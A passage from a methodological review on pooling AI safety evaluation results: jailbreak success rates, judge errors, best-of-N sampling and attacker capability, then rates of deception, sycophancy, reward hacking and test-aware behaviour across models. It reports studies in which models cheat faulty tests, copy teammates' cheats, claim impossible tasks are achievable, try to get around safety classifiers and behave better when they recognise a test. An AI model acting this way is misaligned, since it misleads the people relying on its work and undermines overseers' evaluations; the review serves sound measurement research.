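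Published syntheses differ in which groupings they include. The self-updating review *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pools experiments on people working with AI, using a three-level model in which effects sit inside experiments. It also groups effects by paper as a check. These groupings account for several outcomes coming from one experiment, but not for two experiments using the same AI model. *LLAMA LIMA* has a similar structure, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between studies and 0.39 between effects within a study. Differences between AI models contribute to these figures by an unknown amount. The OpenRouter survey comes closest to the equation above, with random terms for developers and for models within developers.

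Six models are also too few to measure $\sigma_m$ well. An estimate of 0.3 from six models is compatible with anything from about 0.19 to 0.74, even when each model's own effect is known exactly. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a set of memory experiments on six language models, treats the six as fixed in its main analysis. It also reports a second analysis that treats them as a sample from a wider population, with a warning about "substantial imprecision" in the estimated variance between models. On one outcome, 36% of the variance lay between models.

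The second analysis is also limited because it assumes the experimental manipulation has the same effect on every model, though it lets their baseline error rates differ. Its odds ratio of 0.17, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.23, therefore leaves out any differences in the effect between models, and a claim about other models depends on those differences. Allowing for them requires a random slope, a term that lets the manipulation's effect vary from model to model. In a meta-analysis, the term $m_j$ already allows for them, since each $y$ is an effect and not a baseline.

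## Combining jailbreak success rates

Most jailbreak papers report a rate, whereas an uplift trial would report a contrast between groups. The attack success rate is the fraction of harmful requests for which a jailbreak attempt succeeds, according to a judge, which may be a person, a keyword rule or another language model. Papers report this percentage under the same name, but it depends on the requests, the number of tries and the judge as well as on the attack and the model, and papers differ in all of these. A random-effects analysis would treat the resulting differences in rates as variation in true effects and average over them.

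Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that researchers often compare these rates without saying what they estimate. In their framework, the estimand is a probability of success that depends on how success is defined, the distribution of harmful requests, the conditions the attacker works under and the rule for combining several tries. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the two probabilities would be worth comparing even if known exactly (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately measures its own probability (measurement validity). They draw a parallel with medicine, where comparing two-year survival with a treatment to three-year survival without it would not show that the treatment is superior, however large the trials.

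Their main example of incoherence comes from a paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for their new attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for an established one. For the new attack, Huang and colleagues collected 392 responses to each request and had a scoring model choose the most promising one for the judge, while for the established attack they collected only one response. A request that gets a harmful answer only 1% of the time will get at least one in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. The 0.89 therefore estimates how often the model produces a harmful answer at least once in hundreds of tries, and the 0.31 estimates how often it does so in a single try.

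Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests, with no attack, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each. Under generation settings that favour repeated tries, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had earlier compared 17 attacks, also allowing about 50 tries, and the best reached 88% on the same model, but their no-attack baseline had only one try. The two studies used different judges, so the rates are not exactly comparable, but most of that attack's apparent advantage over its baseline probably came from the extra tries. If a study gave its baseline the same number of tries and the same judge as the attack, it could report the difference between them, which is much easier to pool than a success rate alone.

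A high success rate is also weak evidence about safety when many of the requests aren't clearly harmful. Without any attack, the models in Chu and colleagues' comparison answered between 31% and 52% of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities and found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly harmless.

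### Converting between one try and many

If each try on a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$P(\text{success within } K \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

Suppose one paper reports a success rate of 20% with one try per request, and another paper allows ten tries. If every request had the same 20% chance, ten tries would raise the first paper's rate to 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%. If instead a fifth of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, ten tries would still give 20%. Real sets of requests usually fall between these extremes. The middle row of the table assumes that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.4 and 1.6.

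| How the one-try chance varies between requests | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 20% chance | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
| Chances spread out, with many near zero | 20% | 58% | 82% |
| A fifth always succeed, the rest never | 20% | 20% | 20% |

An average success rate over requests therefore gives only limits on the rate for a different number of tries. A one-try rate of 20% is compatible with any ten-try rate from 20% to 89%, and a ten-try rate of 60% is compatible with any one-try rate from 9% to 60%. A reviewer who standardises published rates by putting averages into the formula is assuming that all requests are equally hard.

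Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, show what an analyst can do with data on each request. They fit a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ to the number of successes per request, which implies that for a large number of tries $N$

$$\text{rate}_N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

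where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. A small $a$ means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so the rate climbs slowly. If the analyst already has the rate at $n$ tries, the constant drops out:

$$\text{rate}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{rate}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

In the middle row above, $a$ is 0.4 and the rate at 100 tries is 82%, so the predicted rate at 1,000 tries is about 93%. When Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict measured rates at 1,000 tries, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline.

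They also found a pair of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini where the one with the lower success rate at one try had the higher rate by the fifteenth, so which attack is stronger depends on the number of tries. The method assumes that tries are independent, which is false for adaptive attacks, where each attempt depends on how the model responded to the last. The fitted parameters also apply only to one combination of attack, target, judge and request set, so an analyst cannot reuse them for the next model.

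In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a larger reversal on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. Under the original settings, one attack had a 64% success rate and another had 32%. After they changed the tries so that each attack could produce at most five candidate responses per request, the first attack's rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The change also altered how one of the attacks searched, so the number of tries does not explain the whole reversal, and they ran each version only once. A reviewer should therefore record both the number of tries and how they were organised, for example as five separate searches or a single long search.

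### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Judges make two kinds of error. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is $\pi$, the expected observed rate is

$$\text{observed} = \text{TPR}\times\pi + \text{FPR}\times(1-\pi)$$

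and solving for $\pi$ gives the correction

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\text{observed}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

If a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and the observed success rate is 0.30, the corrected rate is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 at an FPR of 0.10 and 0.05/0.65 = 0.08 at an FPR of 0.25. Two papers that both report 30% may therefore have corrected rates that differ by a factor of three.

The correction also widens the uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates:

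$$SE(\hat\pi)^2 \approx \frac{SE_{\text{obs}}^2+(1-\hat\pi)^2SE_{\text{FPR}}^2+\hat\pi^2SE_{\text{TPR}}^2}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

With 200 requests, the observed 0.30 has a standard error of 0.032. If people had checked the judge on 100 real successes and 100 real failures, the standard error would be 0.050 for the corrected 0.25 and 0.079 for the corrected 0.08, so the latter would be indistinguishable from zero. A synthesis that weights studies by their uncorrected standard errors gives far too much weight to studies with poor judges.

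*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used automated judges on the same human-labelled responses. In one dataset, people had marked 73 of 330 responses as successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, agreed with people on 85.5% of the responses, but only 64.7% of the successes it counted were real. These percentages imply about 55 correct successes, 30 false ones and 18 missed ones. The judge's success rate was therefore 85/330, or 26%, close to the human-labelled rate of 22% because the false and missed successes partly cancelled out. On another model, the errors may not cancel. The best of the six judges had false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9% on the paper's two datasets. Each dataset came from a team that had also proposed one of the judges, so independent data might produce a somewhat different ranking.

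Using one judge for all models does not remove the problem, because its errors vary between models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems have a true success rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The first system still scores 0.60 and the second 0.46, because the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first, but 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. The judge's stricter grading of the second system would lead a reader to conclude wrongly that it was safer.

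*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such differences are common. The paper compared its automated judge with human labels for 600 responses from four recent models. The judge counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. It missed 33% of successes for requests about biology and 11.4% for requests about cyberattacks. Using the overall false positive rate for both topics, the formula would correct an observed success rate of 30% to 43% for biology and 32% for cyberattacks. These figures are only illustrative, because for two of the models the team picked roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had counted as successes and as failures. Error rates from such a sample need reweighting before they go into the formula.

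*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a harder test. Its 6,642 human-labelled responces came from five attacks on four open models, and one automated judge had flagged them all as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful, so a flagged success may mean little. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) The accuracy of four other judges on these responses varied with the attack and the model, and was often close to chance. The set leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would recognise, so it exaggerates how often judges err over a whole experiment.

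The paper corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of counted successes that people confirm. This works in the setting where the precision was measured, but an analyst should not apply the same precision to another model generation, because precision depends on the true success rate. If the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, its precision is 75% when the true success rate is 25%, but only 32% when the true success rate is 5%. Between these two cases, the true rate falls by a factor of five, while the observed rate falls only from 30% to 14%. As models become harder to break, false positives make up more of the reported successes and hide part of the improvement.

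More tries per request make false positives more likely, because the judge could wrongly pass any one of the responses. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed responses would credit an attack with about 39.5% of requests after 50 tries, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. With 392 tries the figure would be 98%. The calculation assumes independent errors, but judges tend to repeat their mistakes on similar responses, so the true inflation is probably smaller. The error rates used in the correction should therefore be measured per request, by checking the whole procedure with the same number of tries.

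### When judges define success differently

The correction assumes that the judges share a definition of success and differ only in their mistakes, but they often disagree about the definition. In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three open models, using 50 requests and three ways of judging. Keyword matching counted a response as a success if it contained no refusal phrase. A classifier trained on human preferences gave a risk score. The third method, which was the strictest for the attack in question, used a language model to score whether the response refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was.

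One type of attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under keyword matching, 94 of 150 (62.7%) under the classifier and 4 of 150 (2.7%) under the language model. It ranked first of the eight under the first two methods and last under the third. For one of the models, the reason is fairly clear, since 31 of 50 responses only restated the request, neither refusing nor helping. Keyword matching counts nearly all responses like these as successes, so its true and false positive rates are almost equal, the denominator of the correction is close to zero, and the correction cannot recover the true success rate.

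No constant factor converts one method's results into another's. A different attack showed the opposite pattern, scoring zero under the classifier and 37.3% under the language model. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the language-model judge against independent labels, so the 2.7% comes from a stricter method and may not be the true rate. The models were also small and mostly old. Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B date from 2023, and only Qwen3-8B is more recent. The study is good evidence that the judging method can change how attacks rank, but very little evidence about how often current systems fail.

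### Figures for recent models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports jailbreak success rates for three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests and the same five judge models, each from a different company. Franco ran two types of attack in full against all three, giving 15,652 attempts per model. Under the headline rule, an attempt succeeded if at least four of the five judges called the response harmful. Franco kept each judge's verdict, so other rules are easy to apply. The last two columns below convert the rates into odds ratios, where a value under 1 means the newer model was harder to jailbreak than Opus 4.8.

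| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Odds ratio, Fable 5 against Opus 4.8 | Odds ratio, Fable 5.1 against Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% | 0.38 | 1.09 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% | 0.46 | 1.46 |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% | 0.60 | 3.09 |

The same Opus 4.8 responses give rates that differ more than sevenfold between the loosest and strictest rules. Individual judges confirmed from 20.0% to 66.5% of the cases that reached the panel. The odds ratio between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 varies much less across rules, and Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule. For Fable 5.1, even the direction of the difference depends on the rule. Contrasts between models are more consistent across rules than raw rates, but an analyst still has to check each one.

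Under the headline rule, jailbreaks succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against the older Fable 5, so safety did not improve steadily with release date. The size of that gap is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker would raise the success rate against any target. Part of the gap also arises because Fable 5 gave a non-empty response to 56.1% of attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that received a response, one of the two attack types succeeded at similar rates against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 (9.7% and 12.1%), but the other succeeded much less often against Fable 5 (0.7% and 9.5%). Whether a refusal to answer counts as safety depends on the research question, and success rates over answered attempts and over all attempts estimate different quantities.

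Timm and colleagues also tested Fable 5, in July 2026, and found no "universal" jailbreaks, meaning attack variants that succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a subject area. Among 1,000 randomly assembled variants, 63 were universal for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Among an expert's 500 variants, 385 were universal for Grok 4.5, 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and again none for the other two models. Yet Franco's strongest attack succeeded on 5.02% of requests to Fable 5. The results are compatible because Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks and counted universal variants, while Franco measured how many requests some attack can get through. Averaging the count of zero with the 5% rate would therefore be meaningless.

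### When pooling is defensible

Jailbreak success rates can be pooled when the studies used the same requests, number of tries, judge and rule for success. The studies must also either test every model against the same fixed set of attacks or search for attacks on each model with the same adaptive procedure, attacker model and budget. A fixed set measures resistance to known attacks, and an adaptive procedure measures resistance to an attacker with a given skill and budget. A synthesis can report both as separate estimates.

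Few papers from different groups meet these conditions. More often, each paper applied its own protocol to several models. The analyst can then calculate the log odds ratio between two models within each paper and pool those ratios instead of the raw rates. This removes protocol effects that are the same for both models, though the Fable 5.1 column shows that some protocol effects remain. The multilevel model from the previous section still needs separate terms for models and papers. Rates close to zero, which are common for fixed attacks on recent models, require other methods, covered in the next section.

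Some mismatches can be repaired if researchers saved their data. Rescoring all the stored responses with one judge applies the same definition of success to old and new studies, even for models that the developer has withdrawn. If the tries were independent, an analyst can use a record of every try to recompute the rate at any smaller number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often defined the rate ambiguously, and they had to run new experiments because logged data was not detailed enough. When neither the responses nor the record of tries survives, it is more honest to list the rate in a table with its conditions than to include it in the average.

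### Attacks and defences change together

Publishing a drug trial doesn't change the disease, but developers of AI models read jailbreak papers and patch widely circulated attacks. Timm and colleagues adapted published attacks instead of copying them because they expected this patching to make exact copies less effective. A published attack therefore becomes less effective against later models partly because it was published. Its success rate may fall from one generation to the next while a slightly different attack works as well as before.

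Franco's results fit this account. Fixed attacks succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Adaptive attacks, run against the same models with the same judges, succeeded on between 4.7% and 8.5% of requests. Someone tracking only the fixed attacks would conclude that the problem was nearly solved. Franco did not run the fixed attacks on older models, so the comparison cannot show that they used to work better, but it does show how much the two kinds of measurement can differ on one model.

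Patching can also be limited to certain subject areas. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the expert's universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to none, while the number in each of the other four subject areas stayed similar or rose. Under one of Franco's attacks, the success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, even though the overall rate rose. An average over subject areas would hide both changes, and it would depend on how many requests each area contributed.

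A fixed test can also show newer models doing worse. *Evolving Security in LLMs* (Wei, Shang and Bai, 2026) ran the same four attacks with the same judge on ten models from 2023 and 2024, and found that newer versions and larger models were not consistently safer. Llama 2 had a lower jailbreak success rate than Llama 3.1 in seven of eight comparisons at similar sizes, although the paper's text says Llama 2 was safer throughout. This evidence is dated, but it is a reason not to assume that success rates fall over time when the data are missing.

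Publication bias raises reported success rates. Researchers usually publish an attack because it works on current models, and attacks that fail on a new model tend to stay unpublished. The literature could therefore show high success rates year after year while models grew harder to break. Analysts can detect some of this bias by recording when each attack became public and when each model was released. The success rate of an attack that predates the model reflects any defenses the developer added against it, while the rate for a newer attack does not. Analysts should separate the two when looking for a trend.

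### The gap in capability between attacker and target

Many adaptive attacks use one language model to attack another, so a success rate depends on the attacker as well as the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how success varied with the capability of each, using more than 600 attacker-target pairs that covered 29 targets. It measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. The success rate against a target fell as the target's score rose, slowly at first and then steeply once that score passed the strongest attacker's.

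For each target they fitted a straight line on the log-odds scale:

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} = k\,\delta + c, \qquad \delta = \ln\frac{A}{1-A}-\ln\frac{T}{1-T}$$

Here $r$ is the success rate, $A$ and $T$ are the benchmark scores of attacker and target as fractions, and $\delta$ is the capability gap. The median line across targets had $k$ = 1.73 and $c$ = −0.79. On that line, an attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest one in the study, would succeed on about 71% of requests to a target that scores 38%, 31% to one that scores 62%, and 7% to one that scores 82%.

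Success tends to track the gap. The fit of success against target capability had an R² of 0.83, but this figure leaves out four early Llama models that were much harder to break than their scores predicted. Excluding them makes the trend look tighter. The 600 pairs also share 29 targets and even fewer attackers, so they contain much less information than 600 independent pairs would. Each rate was the best of four attacks with up to 25 tries on 50 requests, so the percentages above are poor predictions for any other protocol. In the method's favour, a curve fitted to one family of open models, Qwen2.5, came close to the results for newer closed models from OpenAI and Google.

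The finding does not show that capability itself protects a model. More capable models are usually newer, and their developers have often spent more on safety training, so the data cannot separate these causes. The early Llama exceptions suggest that heavy safety training can protect a fairly weak model. The newest targets were from 2025, and in Franco's later results Fable 5.1 was easier to break than its predecessor. An analyst can reasonably use the gap to explain differences between studies, but not to estimate the success rate for an untested model.

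The gap also means that an old result can become outdated even if the target stays the same. Suppose a hospital still uses the target that scores 82%, with unchanged defences. By the fitted line, attackers that score 62% succeed on 7% of requests, but once freely available attackers reach 82%, the rate rises to 31%. The original 7% was correct for the attackers available at the time. A synthesis therefore needs to include the attacker model's name and capability in each row of its data and specify which attackers its estimate covers.

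## Combining rates of deception and other misbehaviour

In most misbehaviour studies, researchers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to misbehave. There is no attacker trying to get a harmful answer, as there is in a jailbreak study. Averaging misbehaviour rates across studies is harder to justify than averaging heart-attack rates across clinical trials, though the two look similar.

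Heart attacks also happen outside trials, so a cardiologist can check a pooled rate against hospital records and reweight it if the trials enrolled too many elderly patients. Nobody keeps a comparable record of the situations in which AI models might misbehave, so a pooled misbehaviour rate cannot be reweighted in this way. Researchers also deliberately choose provocative scenarios, because they learn little from one in which every model behaves well.

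*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 35 workplace scenarios, one for each combination of seven industries and five threats, such as a planned shutdown or a loss of data access. In each scenario, the model works through a few routine tasks and comes across both the threat and an opportunity to do something harmful. The researchers ran every scenario 25 times on each of ten models from five companies. Average misbehaviour rates ranged from almost zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1%, and the two Gemini models had the highest rates. Rates fell to near zero when the researchers removed the threat and the opportunity. If half of the scenarios had lacked both, the model that averaged 62.1% would have averaged about 31%.

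Another test of AI agents, *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), reports misbehaviour rates from 22.37% to 98.23%. In the system card it published with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that it monitored its own staff's use of the model and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Rates from tests that provoke misbehaviour and rates from everyday use can both be correct, but their average would depend mainly on how many studies of each kind the analyst found.

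The rates also change quickly. Developers shape a model's conduct in post-training, the stage after it learns from large amounts of text, and they can change that training between versions. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs of a test that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, while Fable 5.2 cheated in 34%.

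### Zero cases in 100 runs

Many current models never misbehave in a given test, which does not mean that their true rate is zero. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves this chance at 5% is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 100 runs produce no cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01%, the level in Anthropic's monitoring, would take about 30,000 runs with no cases.

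Standard pooling fails when a model has no cases of misbehaviour. The log odds of 0 in 100 are $\ln(0/100)$, which is minus infinity, and the standard error is also infinite. A common fix adds 0.5 to the counts of cases and non-cases. But this turns 0 in 100 into a rate of about 0.5% and 0 in 20 into 2.4%, although neither model misbehaved. It also gives the 0 in 100 about one forty-ninth of the weight of a result of 40 in 100 under the common-effect model. Averaging the raw percentages with inverse-variance weights instead gives the model with no cases infinite weight, because the estimated variance, $p(1-p)/n$, is zero when $p$ is zero.

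A binomial model with random effects avoids both problems by working with the counts:

$$x_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, p_i), \qquad \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \mu + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

Model $i$ misbehaved in $x_i$ of its $n_i$ runs, and $p_i$ is its probability of misbehaving in each run. When $x_i$ is zero, the model contributes a finite probability, $(1-p_i)^{n_i}$, to the likelihood, so the analyst doesn't have to add anything to the count or drop the model.

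| Model | Runs with misbehaviour | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% to 3.6% |
| B | 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| C | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| D | 40 | 30.3% to 50.3% |
| E | 80 | 70.8% to 87.3% |

(The limit for model A is 3.6% and not 3% because these intervals allow for error on both sides.)

The mean rate is 25.4%, and no model is within 14 percentage points of it. Someone who relied on the mean would greatly overestimate the risk from model A and underestimate the risk from model E by a factor of three. The binomial model puts the centre of the distribution at about 8%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 in log odds. It handles the zero correctly, but 8% doesn't describe any of the five models. The fitted distribution is so wide that a sixth model's rate could fall anywhere from below 0.1% to about 95%.

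A report is more useful if it gives every model's rate with its interval, the range (0% to 80%), and the share of models above a threshold chosen before seeing the results. With a threshold of 10%, that share is two in five. Five models are too few to estimate the share precisely for models in general, and its 95% interval runs from 5% to 85%. Model C's interval also includes the threshold, so the report should mark that model as uncertain.

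### One test, several generations

When one team gives the same test to many models, differences between scenarios no longer affect the comparison. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) sent 350 prompts to eight Gemini models from three generations between October 2025 and January 2026. The prompts invite sycophancy, for example by demanding praise or claiming expertise in support of something false. A judge model scored each response from 1 (neutral, or an appropriate refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement). Without added instructions, the mean score was 1.90 for Gemini 2.0, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 and 2.01 for Gemini 3.0.

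The confidence intervals are about 0.15 wide, so the rise and fall are much larger than sampling error. Someone with data from only the first two generations would have predicted a further rise. Model size did not predict sycophancy any better. In generation 2.5 the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash, but in generation 3.0 it was slightly less so.

The comparison between generations is more reliable than the scores. Keough's judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the models tested. It scored responses about half a point higher than an outside judge, DeepSeek V3, but the gap was similar for all three generations. Its severity scores correlated only weakly (0.23) with those of five human raters, who were Keough, three family members and one other person. A pass-or-fail measure would have missed most of the behaviour. The judge passed 95.6% of all responses on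 whether the model refused, yet 27.2% of them scored 2 or higher for sycophancy.

Anthropic has repeated one cheating test across several system cards. The test gives a model coding tasks that have no honest solution and counts how often the model tries to cheat the automated tests, with and without a prompt telling it not to. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the results for five models. The last column converts these results into odds ratios, where a value below 1 means the prompt reduced cheating.

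| Model | Default | With the prompt | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% | 0.41 |
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 0.73 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% | 0.57 |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0.42 |
| Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% | 0.17 |

The default rates barely differ, so a synthesis that recorded only those would show no change. With the prompt, however, the rate fell from 37.5% for Opus 4.6 to 12.5% for Opus 4.7. All ten percentages are multiples of 2.5, as they would be with 40 runs per cell. If that is the sample size, each default rate is uncertain by about plus or minus 15 percentage points, and the differences between them could easily be chance.

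### Cheating in groups of agents

Even a fixed test on a fixed model can give very different rates when the surroundings change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task.

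Working alone, the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. With an empty record, 4 of 68 agents cheated, but 30 of 68 did after reading one extra sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Two research groups' setups could easily differ by a sentence like that without either group reporting it.

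The choice of problem also had a large effect. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating on the first problem reached 30% within three rounds when honest agents posted no warnings. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The setting did not always matter more than the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. By the formula above, that rules out a true rate of failing to report over 3.5% if the runs were independent. But most of Vaid's experiments ran 14 problems six times each. If the six runs of a problem always ended the same way, the 84 runs would count as only 14 independent runs, and the limit would be 19%. Vaid also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so even the ranking of developers may depend on the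 setting. Most of Vaid's experiments used a planted first cheat and a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, which limits what they show about real deployments.

Vaid's pooled results show how much the treatment of zeros matters. A logistic mixed model of the individual runs, similar to the binomial model above, estimated that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119 (95% confidence interval 72 to 197). A conventional random-effects meta-analysis of log odds ratios gave an odds ratio of 63.4, but it dropped any comparison with no cheating in either condition, which excluded Claude. The mixed model kept Claude's runs but assumed the same effect for every AI model, and an AI model that never cheats provides almost no information about an odds ratio. Neither figure therefore describes Claude, whose result should be reported on a separate line.

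### Drift that looks like improvement

Misbehaviour rates can fall because newer models recognise that they are in a test. When peralice added a line to the start of the shortcut test saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one test, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a coding task whose weaknesses nobody had planted, and it seemed to overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5. Some of the drop from 57% to 34% between the two versions may therefore reflect better test recognition.

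If a model recognises a share $r$ of its test runs, the observed rate is a mixture:

$$\text{observed} = r\,p_{\text{recognised}} + (1-r)\,p_{\text{unrecognised}}$$

Suppose a model cheats in 10% of the runs it recognises as tests and 40% of those it does not. If an earlier version recognises 10% of runs and a later one recognises 60%, the observed cheating rate falls from 37% to 22%, even though the rate is still 40% in the unrecognised runs, which best resemble real use.

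There is evidence that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found signs of test recognition influencing a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour, which an analyst would need to correct for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports improvement on most alignment measures, along with a significant rise in how often the model remarks that it is being tested. Counting such remarks is not enough, though, because Opus 4.6 made fewer of them but could often tell tests from real use without saying so, according to its system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude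 Opus 4.6*.

Results can also be missing because a model recognises the tests. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for a set of scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic had reported results for earlier models, but Haiku 4.5 showed many clear signs of recognising the tests. Pooling only the published rates would leave out the models that recognise tests most readily, so analysts should list such results as withheld.

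Tests can also leak into training data. Compagna's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a test of that model by the security company Endor Labs on 200 real vulnerability-repair tasks. According to Clauday's *Endor Labs Tested Fable 5 on Real Security Work*, the company confirmed cheating on 38 of them, almost always because the model reproduced a published fix it had seen in training. Published misbehaviour scenarios, and discussions of how a model ought to respond to them, could leak in the same way, though this is an inference from coding tests. A model might then behave well in those scenarios and no better elsewhere.

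New test items reduce the risk of leakage. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with puzzles about whether a chain of contacts connects two people, using randomly combined names so that no model could have memorised the answers. One measure was how often a model got a long puzzle wrong but correctly answered an easier question contained in it. More capable models were not consistently less deceptive. When repeating a test, researchers can run the old public scenarios alongside new ones of the same type. If a model does much better on the old ones, leakage is a likely explanation.

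### Pooling differences instead of rates

As with jailbreaks, pooling within-study contrasts reduces many of these problems. For misbehaviour, each contrast can compare the same model with and without pressure, or with and without a mitigation. Measuring both conditions in one session also helps. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a gap of 0.083 that shrank to 0.002 once the researchers measured both groups together.

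In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models software tasks with impossible or conflicting requirements. They counted a response as deceptive if the model recognised the problem but still presented the goal as achievable. Each model answered 60 tasks in Chinese and in English, first as plain requests and then with added pressure, such as a warning about the consequences of failure. The odds ratios below come from their percentages.

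| Model | Neutral | Pressure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5% | 55.0% | 48 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 35.8% | 60.8% | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 71.7% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 95.8% | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.0% | 97.5% | 9.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 90.8% | 96.7% | 2.9 |

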